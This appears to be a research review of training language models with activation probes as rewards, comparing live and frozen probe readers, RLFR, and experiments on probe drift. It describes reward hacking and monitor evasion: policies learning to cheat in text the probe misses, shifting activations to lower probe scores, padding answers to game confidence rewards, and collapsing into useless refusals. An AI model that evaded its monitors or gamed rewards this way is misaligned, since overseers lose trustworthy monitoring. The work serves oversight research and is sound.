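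The shift was largest at layer 22, which the probe read, and smaller at layer 18. Layer 9 hardly changed, and scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. This pattern suggests a response to the probe, but it is not conclusive, because Wong and colleagues had picked layer 22 as the layer where the probe worked best. A general change in how the network represents cheating might also be most visible there.

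Other runs discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. Some policies in these runs still learned to cheat by writing text that the probe missed, but their activations did not shift, so learning to cheat was not enough to cause the shift in this set-up. The penalty itself may have contributed, although discarding answers also changes which texts the policy learns from.

The shift sometimes occurred even when the behaviour was prevented. In one run, Wong and colleagues lowered the probe's threshold so that it flagged about 60% of answers early in training. The policy never learned to cheat, so every flag was a false alarm. By update 400 the probe flagged almost nothing, and its scores on the same answers had fallen by about 0.2. The penalty favoured lower scores for honest answers, and part of the reduction came from changed activations.

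## Experiments that separate changed text from changed activations

During training, a probe's average score can fall because the policy writes different text or because the same text now produces different activations. We cannot tell which happened from the score alone, because both the text and the network have changed by the end of a run.

### Reading one model's text with another model

A language model can process text that it did not write, so researchers can vary the writer and the reader separately. Let S(writer, reader) be the average probe score when one model writes the texts and the probe scores a second model's activations on them. With a live reader, the training log contains S(old, old) at the start and S(new, new) at the end. Running the trained model's text through the untrained model gives a third number, S(new, old), which splits the change in two:

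S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, old) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(new, old)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the new text with the reader held fixed, and the second measures the effect of the changed activations with the text held fixed. They equal the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation.

| | The untrained model gives the new text a lower score than the old text | The untrained model gives the new text the same score as the old text |
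|---|---|---|
| **The same text scores lower in the trained model** | Both the text and the activations contributed to the fall. | The activations changed, and the original probe may have become less reliable. |
| **The same text scores the same in both models** | The policy writes different text, and the probe reads any given text as before. | Neither changed the average, so a fall in the log probably reflects noise or different prompts. |

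A policy whose result falls in the lower left cell may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat in words that score lower. Only a separate check of its behaviour can distinguish the two.

The result can also depend on which text the two models read. The equation uses the trained model's text, but Fel and colleagues tested their probes on games that the untrained model had played. A test on the untrained model's text can miss a change in the activations that occurs only after phrases the policy has recently learned. If the trained model has stopped cheating, however, its text contains no cheating on which to test the probe. A developer who wants to use the original probe as a monitor would therefore need to test it on both kinds of text.

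### A student experiment on sycophancy

A student report for a Stanford course made this comparison for sycophancy. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 200 updates on questions with two possible answers, in which the user always says the wrong answer is right. To find a direction for sycophancy, the student ran the model with instructions to please the user and again with instructions to be accurate, then took the difference between the average activations at layer 20. Adding twice this direction to the model's activations raised a language-model judge's sycophancy rating from 4 to 90 out of 100, so the direction can influence what the model writes.

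In the first experiment with a penalty, a correct answer earned 1, and the student subtracted up to 1 based on the judge's rating of how much the answer deferred to the user. The reward did not include the activations. On 200 held-out prompts, the judge's rating fell by 4.4 points with one random seed and 7.5 with another. But the projection, which measures how far the activations point along the sycophancy direction, rose by 0.29 and 0.22. These increases are about a tenth of the projection's standard deviation across the untrained model's answers.

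For the first seed, the model's projection rose by 0.29 after training, even though its answers became less sycophantic. Nearly all of this increase came from the changed text rather than from a change in the model's internals. When the student ran the trained model's answers through the untrained model, the projection rose by 0.32.

In another run, the student also subtracted the projection, measured in standard deviations, from the reward. The student trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. The student switched off the added weights when computing the projection for the reward, so this projection came from a frozen copy of the untrained model.

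| Penalties in the reward | Change in projection, read by the untrained model | Change in projection, read by the trained model | Difference on the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating | +0.32 | +0.29 | −0.03 |
| Judge's rating and projection | −2.01 | −2.76 | −0.75 |

About 73% of the fall in the second row came from the text. The judge's rating fell by only 1.7 points, which could be chance, so the policy learned to write answers with a much lower projection without clearly deferring less to the user.

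The remaining 27% appeared only when the trained model read the answers. A side effect of updating shared weights explains this better than the student's suggestion that the policy changed its own processing to help satisfy the probe. The reward depended on the projection in the untrained model, so a lower projection in the trained model did not increase the reward. The evidence is limited to one seed, and the student did not run the same comparison for a model trained only on correctness, which might have drifted too.

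### Drift when the reward contains no probe

An experiment posted on LessWrong in July 2026 measured drift when only correct answers were rewarded. Its author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on arithmetic, which raised the accuracy of sampled answers from 50% to 89%. The author then ran the same correct solutions through both the trained model and a frozen copy of the original.

Training had changed the weights by only about 0.03% on average. The activations barely differed in the first layers, but the effects added up across layers, and the difference reached about 25% of the activations' size in the last layer. Random weight changes of the same size shifted the deep activations about a hundred times less.

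Some drift in the last layers is hard to avoid, because the final activations determine the probability of each possible next token. If the output matrix stays the same, the model can change those probabilities only by changing these activations. A probe near the end of the network may therefore drift under any reward that changes the policy, though earlier layers are less constrained.

A change in the activations affects a linear probe's score only if the change has a component along the probe's direction. The July experiment measured the total change but did not test whether a probe fitted to the original model still worked.

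*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this in a preliminary run on four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained from base models by reinforcement learning alone. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests to the base models and applied them unchanged to the trained ones. On the same prompts, each trained model's activations differed from its base model's by only 0.6–1.8% of their size, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

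These changes are far smaller than the 25% in the July experiment, but the two studies used different models and texts. The July experiment used the kind of solutions that training had made more likely, while Tsatsos used short prompts written by other people. Tsatsos warns that these models had changed too little to show whether probes survive reinforcement learning in general.

The main experiment in the same paper tested a larger change, distillation, which here means fine-tuning a model on text from a stronger one. Distillation rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 31–35°, but the original probes' AUROC changed by no more than about 0.01 on the main test set. As in the harmlessness experiments of Fel and colleagues, the amount of rotation poorly predicted whether the probe still worked.

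### Which activations change

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training on mathematics. They fitted one sparse autoencoder per layer to the pooled activations from all checkpoints, so that each feature had the same meaning throughout. They measured the features at the last token of the prompt, so every checkpoint had processed the same text.

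The drift was small and gradual, and most of it was in about ten features. The largest change in any feature's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Many of the features that grew stronger represented formatting, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around equations. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 updates.

If a probe partly relies on formatting, stronger formatting features in the model could raise its score on the same text, even if the model's representation of correctness had not changed. This could happen, for example, if correct solutions in the probe's original data tended to have clear steps. Drift early in training would also affect short experiments.

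Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B during training on correct answers. They planted mistakes in arithmetic solutions and fitted new probes at every checkpoint to detect them. For one kind of mistake, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 with no clear trend, and the other kinds gave similar results. Another probe distinguished early from late checkpoints with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at intermediate steps.

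Bangera and Gupta suggest that developers could keep using a probe fitted before training, but they did not test this, because they fitted a new probe every time. They also let the model rewrite the rest of each solution after the planted mistake, so some of the differences between checkpoints may come from the changed text.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) shows that probes can fail much faster. Probes fitted to its models fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. A linear correction, fitted to activations from before and after that training on the same inputs, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. The result concerns continued training in general, so it shows that drift can break a probe but doesn't estimate how much drift reinforcement learning causes.

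### Why few changed weights do not mean little drift

Reinforcement learning appears to change few weights, so one might expect it to preserve probes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this kind of training and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts, left only 6–15% unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds fewer changed weights after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

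*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes rounding as one of several reasons why the weight changes look sparse. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a change of 0.00005.

The number of changed weights is also a poor measure of drift. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every weight matrix, and these changes could affect almost every direction in the activations. In the July experiment, weight changes of 0.03% shifted the last layer's activations by a quarter of their size. To find out whether training has affected a probe, developers have to compare its scores on the same text before and after training.

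### What a control run needs to match

Ordinary training also causes drift, so researchers need to train a second policy from the same starting model, with the same prompts and number of updates but no probe in the reward. The effect of the probe reward is the difference in drift between the two policies. For example, if the probe's score on a fixed set of cheating answers fell by 0.20 with the probe reward and by 0.15 without it, the probe reward would account for only 0.05 of the 0.20 drop.

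Experiments need a control even when they record which weights changed, because a probe reward may appear to target weights that any reward would have changed. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, and found that they changed the same regions of the weight matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in random seed, and found that about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

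Removing the probe from the reward can also change the policy's behaviour, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. On Countdown, the activations on forbidden calls may differ only because the policy without a penalty makes these calls constantly, while the one with a probe penalty has stopped making them.

Training a third policy on Countdown would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could penalise it whenever it opened target.txt, without using its activations. It should then stop peeking, as the policy with the probe penalty did. If its activations drifted just as much as that policy's, the change in behaviour would be enough to explain the drift. If they drifted less, and the difference held across several seeds, the probe penalty would be the more likely cause.

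### Why a probe penalty may add drift in some tasks but not others

Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that representations drifted during training both with and without a probe penalty. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that, when the reward required the behaviour the probe flagged, the probe's score still fell on identical text, though by less.

These findings are compatible if the extra drift depends on whether the policy can earn the reward without the flagged behaviour. If it can, training can lower the penalty by making honest answers more common. Once nearly all answers are honest, little cheating is left to penalise, and the task reward alone may account for most of the drift.

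If the reward requires the flagged behaviour, giving up that behaviour to lower the score also loses the reward. The penalty still favours versions of the behaviour that score lower. The resulting updates can also lower the score of a fixed text, because the same weights process it.

The run in which Wong and colleagues' probe raised only false alarms fits this account. The policy was already honest, so it could not avoid the penalty by behaving better, and its activations shifted instead.

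This is still a hypothesis, because the studies differ in more than whether honest answers could earn the reward. A direct test would keep the model and probe fixed, vary only how hard the task is to solve honestly, and compare each policy with a control trained without the probe. If the hypothesis is right, the drift beyond that seen in the control should grow as honest solutions become harder to find.

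## What a frozen copy closes and what it leaves open

If the probe runs on a separate network with frozen weights, drift in the policy's activations cannot alter the reward. Goodfire used this arrangement in *Features as Rewards* to train Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. Goodfire calls the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

### How RLFR works

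The prompts come from about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers in fields such as medicine, law and history. Before training, Gemma answered some of these questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, then labelled each checkable claim in the answers as supported or false. Goodfire fitted two monitoring probes to these labels. One finds the claims in an answer, and the other estimates whether each claim is false.

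When the second probe flags a claim, the policy receives a new prompt to keep, retract or correct it. The policy writes several responses, and two more probes score them, one for retractions and one for corrections. Goodfire had fitted these reward probes to Gemini's grades. During training, they run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processes the policy's text.

The frozen copy also gives written ratings of how legible each response is and whether it stays on topic. The reward is the product of these ratings and the probe's score. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so Goodfire added a term that keeps the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40. CISPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, updates the policy's weights for 360 steps.

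On held-out prompts, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only part of this reduction comes from training. The trained policy without any probes attached accounts for 10 percentage points. Another 35 come from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer while the model is still writing it, which makes later claims more careful. The same effect occurs in the untrained model, where it reduces hallucinations by about 25 points. The remaining 13 points come from the claims that the insertions repair. The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the reward probes to choose among them.

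The 10 points are a by-product, because the rewards covered only the short responses to flagged claims, not the long answers. The policy made almost as many checkable claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so a drop in the number of claims does not explain the gain.

### The probes on the trained policy's activations

A second 12-billion-weight model takes a lot of memory, so a developer who wants a monitor after training would rather apply the probes to the policy itself. Goodfire did this with both pairs of probes.

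On validation data from before training, the probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94. On the trained policy's activations, with a fixed threshold, 85% of the claims the monitoring probes flagged were hallucinations, and the probes caught 56% of all hallucinations. When Goodfire kept the corrections out of the answers, the figures were 88% and 61%.

These numbers cannot be used to measure how much drift degraded the probes. The share of hallucinations caught depends on a threshold, while AUROC does not. The later test was also harder, because the classifying probe worked on claims selected by the first probe, whereas Gemini selected the claims in the validation data. A fair comparison would run the same test on the untrained policy's activations.

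Goodfire used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 responses twice, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with activations from the trained policy. In this test, which used one seed, the shares of hallucinations fixed and retracted were essentially the same, so the drift over 360 updates had left the ranking of responses mostly intact. The test would not detect drift that raised every score equally, but such drift would cause false alarms in a monitor with a fixed threshold.

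### What freezing adds to a detached score

Goodfire says the probes kept working because the gradient was blocked. But CISPO, like other policy-gradient algorithms, would not have sent a gradient through the probes even if they had been run on the live policy.

Goodfire also concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". RLFR could not test this because the reward did not depend on the policy's representations, so changing them would not have raised it, however easy that was. A test would need a second run with the same probes on the live policy. The nearest evidence is the 50-update comparison by Fel and colleagues, in which live and frozen readers tied.

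Freezing the reader keeps each text's score the same throughout training. In the earlier example with one trainable weight w, the scores of the two texts converged with a live reader when u = 1, so training stalled. With a frozen reader, the rewards stay at −0.5 and +0.5.

| After 25 updates | Live reader | Frozen reader |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the penalised text | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Probability of the penalised text | 52% | 22% |
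| Original probe's score for the penalised text, on the policy's activations | 0.04 | −0.62 |
| Original probe's score for the other text, on the policy's activations | −0.04 | 0.62 |

The frozen reader changes the behaviour much more than the live reader does. But w keeps falling and turns negative at about the eleventh update. By update 25, the original probe gives the penalised text the lower score, so a monitor on the policy would rank the two texts in the wrong order, even though the reward was correct throughout. With the live reader, the feedback that ruined the reward also stopped w from moving further. With u = −1, a frozen reader would have widened the gap between the scores, and the monitor would have kept working.

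A frozen copy keeps the reward from drifting, but the policy can still drift because updates pass through shared weights.

A frozen copy helps a developer who chooses among several trained models by their probe scores. Networks that differ only by a rotation of their internal representations get the same score, so the choice no longer favours the one whose concepts have rotated away from the probe.

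### Four hundred and a thousand updates

Fel and colleagues continued two of their harmlessness runs with a frozen reader, to 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama. The reversal in the example did not occur. When applied to the trained policies' own activations, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama, close to its 0.87 before training. Harmfulness on the main set of harmful prompts stayed at 0.01.

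Meanwhile, the answers became useless. Responses to harmful prompts grew to the 256-token limit and consisted of moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases. When asked for a defamatory article about a US president, Mistral produced a disclaimer that it was not a lawyer and a long condemnation of illegal activity. Llama produced run-on clauses about ethics and legal advice that barely formed sentences. The share of safe prompts answered fell from 98% to 40% for Mistral and to 58% for Llama.

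The frozen reader correctly read these answers as harmless. As in the shorter runs, only the KL penalty discouraged refusals, and it was too weak. The answers' length may come from the way the penalty sums later tokens' scores. If refusal phrases score below zero, writing more of them lowers the penalty.

Training with gradients through the probe ended worse. Mistral's answers broke down into repeated letters and commas, and by update 400 the original probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.30. The probe usually scored harmful answers below safe ones, the same kind of reversal as in the example. A refitted linear probe still reached an AUROC of 0.83–0.87, so the information distinguishing harmful from safe answers had survived in another form.

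The frozen reader did not keep every part of the policy readable. On Llama, the original probes at all layers stayed within 0.03 of a control run without a harm penalty. On Mistral, the probes in the final layers, where drift is hardest to avoid, fell further below the control. A developer who plans to monitor the policy has to test the probe at the layer where it will run.

### What a second network cannot reveal

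A frozen copy receives only the text. Two policies that write the same words get the same score, whatever they computed while writing them.

Fel and colleagues distinguish between expressing a concept and relying on it. In their example of a model that screens job applications, another model can detect that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the screening model's decision depended on it. For the same reason, a frozen copy can help to penalise harmful content, but it cannot show that the policy behaved well only because it had detected a test. Most of Nanda's examples of what one might want to specify through internals concerned what a model relies on.

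The limitation does not show at the start of training, because the copy and the policy are then the same network and have the same activations on any text. As the policy learns, the copy's activations become those of one model processing another model's text. Suppose the policy learns that the Countdown target is always the lowest number in the interval and then solves each puzzle at once. A copy from before training has not learned this pattern. Its activations on an immediate correct answer might resemble its activations on text from a policy that had opened the forbidden file, so the probe might penalise an honest game.

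A frozen copy works better for RLFR than it would for most tasks, because whether a claim is false depends on the claim and the world, not on why the policy made it.

The policy's text also changes during training. Developers fit the probe to text from before training, while the policy moves towards text that scores well, including phrasings that were rare or absent in the probe's data. How the probe behaves on this new text depends heavily on its direction. Fel and colleagues tried several probes on the same frozen copies, then tested the policies with answers that began with a few compliant words. Harmfulness was 0.04 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama when the reward was a difference-of-means probe, and between 0.31 and 0.44 with the other probes. Freezing does not explain this difference, because all of the probes were frozen.

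### Selection with no training at all

An internal score can mislead even when nobody updates any weights. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested this on Octo-Base, a robot-control model that proposes short sequences of actions. In a small pilot, features from a sparse autoencoder had shown some association with success. So at each step in a simulator, the experimenters sampled several action sequences and had the robot carry out the one with the highest feature score.

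The actions chosen by feature score scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot did not succeed more often. On four test episodes, the unmodified model succeeded in all four, and the experimenters' own sampling code without reranking succeeded in three. Choosing by feature score, choosing by a random feature, and choosing at random each succeeded once. The experiment involved no gradient or drift, so neither stop-gradient nor a frozen copy could have helped.

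With only four episodes, the result is evidence that a higher internal score need not bring any benefit, but it doesn't establish that pursuing a higher score did harm. Random choice did just as badly, so the drop from three successes to one may come from switching between proposed sequences.

A good probe can work well for picking the best response from a batch. On Countdown, Yeung and Ramaswamy used their correctness probe to pick the best of 16 answers, which raised accuracy from 55% to 67%, but accuracy collapsed when they used the same kind of probe as the reward. With RLFR's reward probes, the response chosen from the untrained model's samples kept improving up to 256 candidates, where the probes beat Gemma's own written ratings by nearly 15 percentage points. Picking from a batch can only return text that the current policy already writes, whereas training repeats the selection hundreds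 of times, each time from a policy that the previous round has changed.

### A frozen scorer that failed before a live one

One experiment suggests that freezing can make matters worse. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models on mathematics problems with their own confidence as the only reward. For each token, if the vocabulary has V entries and the model gives entry v the probability p(v), the confidence is:

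c = −(1/V) Σ log(V × p(v))

This is zero when all entries are equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates on fewer of them. With two entries, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.51. The reward, which Zhao and colleagues call self-certainty, is the average of c over the answer.

One run computed the score with the current policy, and another computed it with a frozen copy of the starting model. With the frozen copy, the policy learned at around update 100 to exploit the score by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the current policy did the scoring.

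The exploit resembles using filler to dilute an average probe score. Suppose a real answer has 300 tokens with an average confidence of 15, and the policy adds 300 easily predicted tokens that average 25. The reward rises from 15 to 20, although the real answer is unchanged.

A fixed scorer could be easier to exploit because a trick that works once keeps working. Padding that adds 5 to the reward at update 100 still adds 5 at update 1,000, so training can keep strengthening and refining it. With a live scorer, the scores of ordinary answers also change. Reinforcing an answer makes its tokens more probable, which tends to raise the policy's confidence in similar answers. Ordinary answers may then score as high as padded ones, which would remove the incentive to pad because GRPO rewards only differences within a group. A live scorer also always scores text that it would write itself, while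 a frozen one scores text that is less and less like its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the live reward works because it changes along with the policy, but the comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

Results from longer training are evidence against the safety of a live scorer. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the live method on other models. On Qwen3-1.7B, average confidence rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy fell from 73% to zero. Accuracy also ended at zero on a Llama model with three billion weights. In one late answer, the model repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of a number but left out 142, which it had already calculated. Its confidence was higher than before the decline.

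So both kinds of scorer failed, and which fails first may depend on the model and the task. The comparison is also weak evidence about probes, because self-certainty depends only on next-token probabilities. Rotating the policy's activations leaves those probabilities unchanged, so a live confidence score lacks the weakness that freezing removes from a live probe. Letting gradients flow through the score still made a difference. When Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty directly as a loss, the model exploited it and performance collapsed, while the same score as a live reward trained reliably in their runs.

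### Limits on divergence and length

After their long runs, Fel and colleagues concluded that a KL or length constraint must still limit the pressure on the text. Those runs already had both a 256-token cap on answers and a KL penalty that tied the policy to a teacher model.

Yeung and Ramaswamy's collapsed runs also had a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, and Zhao and colleagues used 0.005 by default. As the earlier calculation showed, the penalty has to be strong enough to counter the particular exploit, but a stronger penalty also limits the intended change. Zhao and colleagues got the best accuracy with moderate weights.

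A length limit would make it harder for a policy to append a solved problem, but it wouldn't restrict what the policy writes within the limit. In the long runs, the policies filled the available space with refusals. Changing how the reward combines token scores may do more. Lu and colleagues replaced the average confidence with comparisons at ten levels, from an answer's most certain tokens to its least certain. One answer beats another only if it wins on at least eight levels, so a few extremely confident tokens can no longer decide the outcome. To earn a reward, an answer must beat at least three quarters of the others.

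With this method, accuracy on the training problems fell by 4 percentage points between the middle and end of training on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 44 points with the average. The method also ignores short answers, but this rule does not explain most of the gain. In a separate set of runs, accuracy ended at 62.7% with the average, 65.2% with the length rule added, and 72.7% with the full method. The scorer was live in all of these runs, so it is still unclear whether the comparisons would protect a frozen scorer.

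### A second score that multiplies the first

RLFR's on-topic and legibility ratings address the failure in the long runs more directly. RLFR multiplies the scores, so a high score on one measure cannot make up for a very low score on another. Suppose an empty response gets 1.0 from the probe and 0.1 for staying on topic, while a mediocre but relevant one gets 0.5 for both. Adding the scores would rank the empty response higher, 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them ranks it lower, 0.1 to 0.25.

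This may be why RLFR's policy did not drift into boilerplate over 360 updates. Responses that addressed nothing in particular lost reward, and the 60-to-40 ratio kept the policy from retracting everything. The harmlessness runs had no such terms. But the tasks and models also differ, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the ratings, or RLFR's success to the frozen copy.

Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's estimate by the reward from an exact check, which gave 1 for a correct Countdown answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for an unreadable one. Accuracy did not collapse over 100 updates. It ended at 61.7%, compared with 60.7% for the check alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Multiplying the two therefore made the probe safe to include, but the experiment did not show that including it was worthwhile. The method also can't be used on tasks without an exact check,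 where developers most want an internal reward.

The cap on the reward for wrong answers is also weaker than it appears if the algorithm divides advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. Take a group of two wrong answers with probe estimates of 0.9 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0.09 and 0.02, but after the division their advantages are +1 and −1, so the probe alone determines a full-strength update. Yeung and Ramaswamy used an algorithm without this division, so the advantages would be +0.07 and −0.07.

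In RLFR, the same frozen Gemma produces both the ratings and the activations for the probes. A text that causes an error in this model could raise all the factors together. Ratings from a different model would be less likely to share the error, but they would require running another network.

### Probes kept out of the reward

A developer can also fit additional probes and never train on their scores. Running such a probe on the frozen copy can expose text that specifically exploits the reward probe, because the reward then rises without the additional probe's score improving. Running it on the trained policy tests whether the concept is still readable there. RLFR's monitoring probes come close to this second use, since their scores were never part of the reward.

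Two probes fitted to the same examples can make the same errors. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's data, orderly-looking reasoning tended to accompany correct answers, so a second probe fitted to those answers would probably have rewarded the same stock phrases. An extra harm probe would not have caught the failure in the long runs by Fel and colleagues either, because it would have correctly classified the answers as harmless. They detected the failure by counting how many safe prompts the policy still answered.

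Goodfire used Gemini with web search as an outside check to grade the final answers. The same grading procedure had produced the probes' training labels, so if Gemini made a consistent mistake, the probes could have learned it and the check would have missed it. Goodfire also audited samples by hand.

Held-out probes gradually lose their value if developers use them to choose checkpoints or revise the reward, because that is also selection. RLFR does something similar with its reward probes, using them to choose among 32 responses after training. A high score from those probes is then weak evidence that the chosen response is good, because the response was chosen for its high score.
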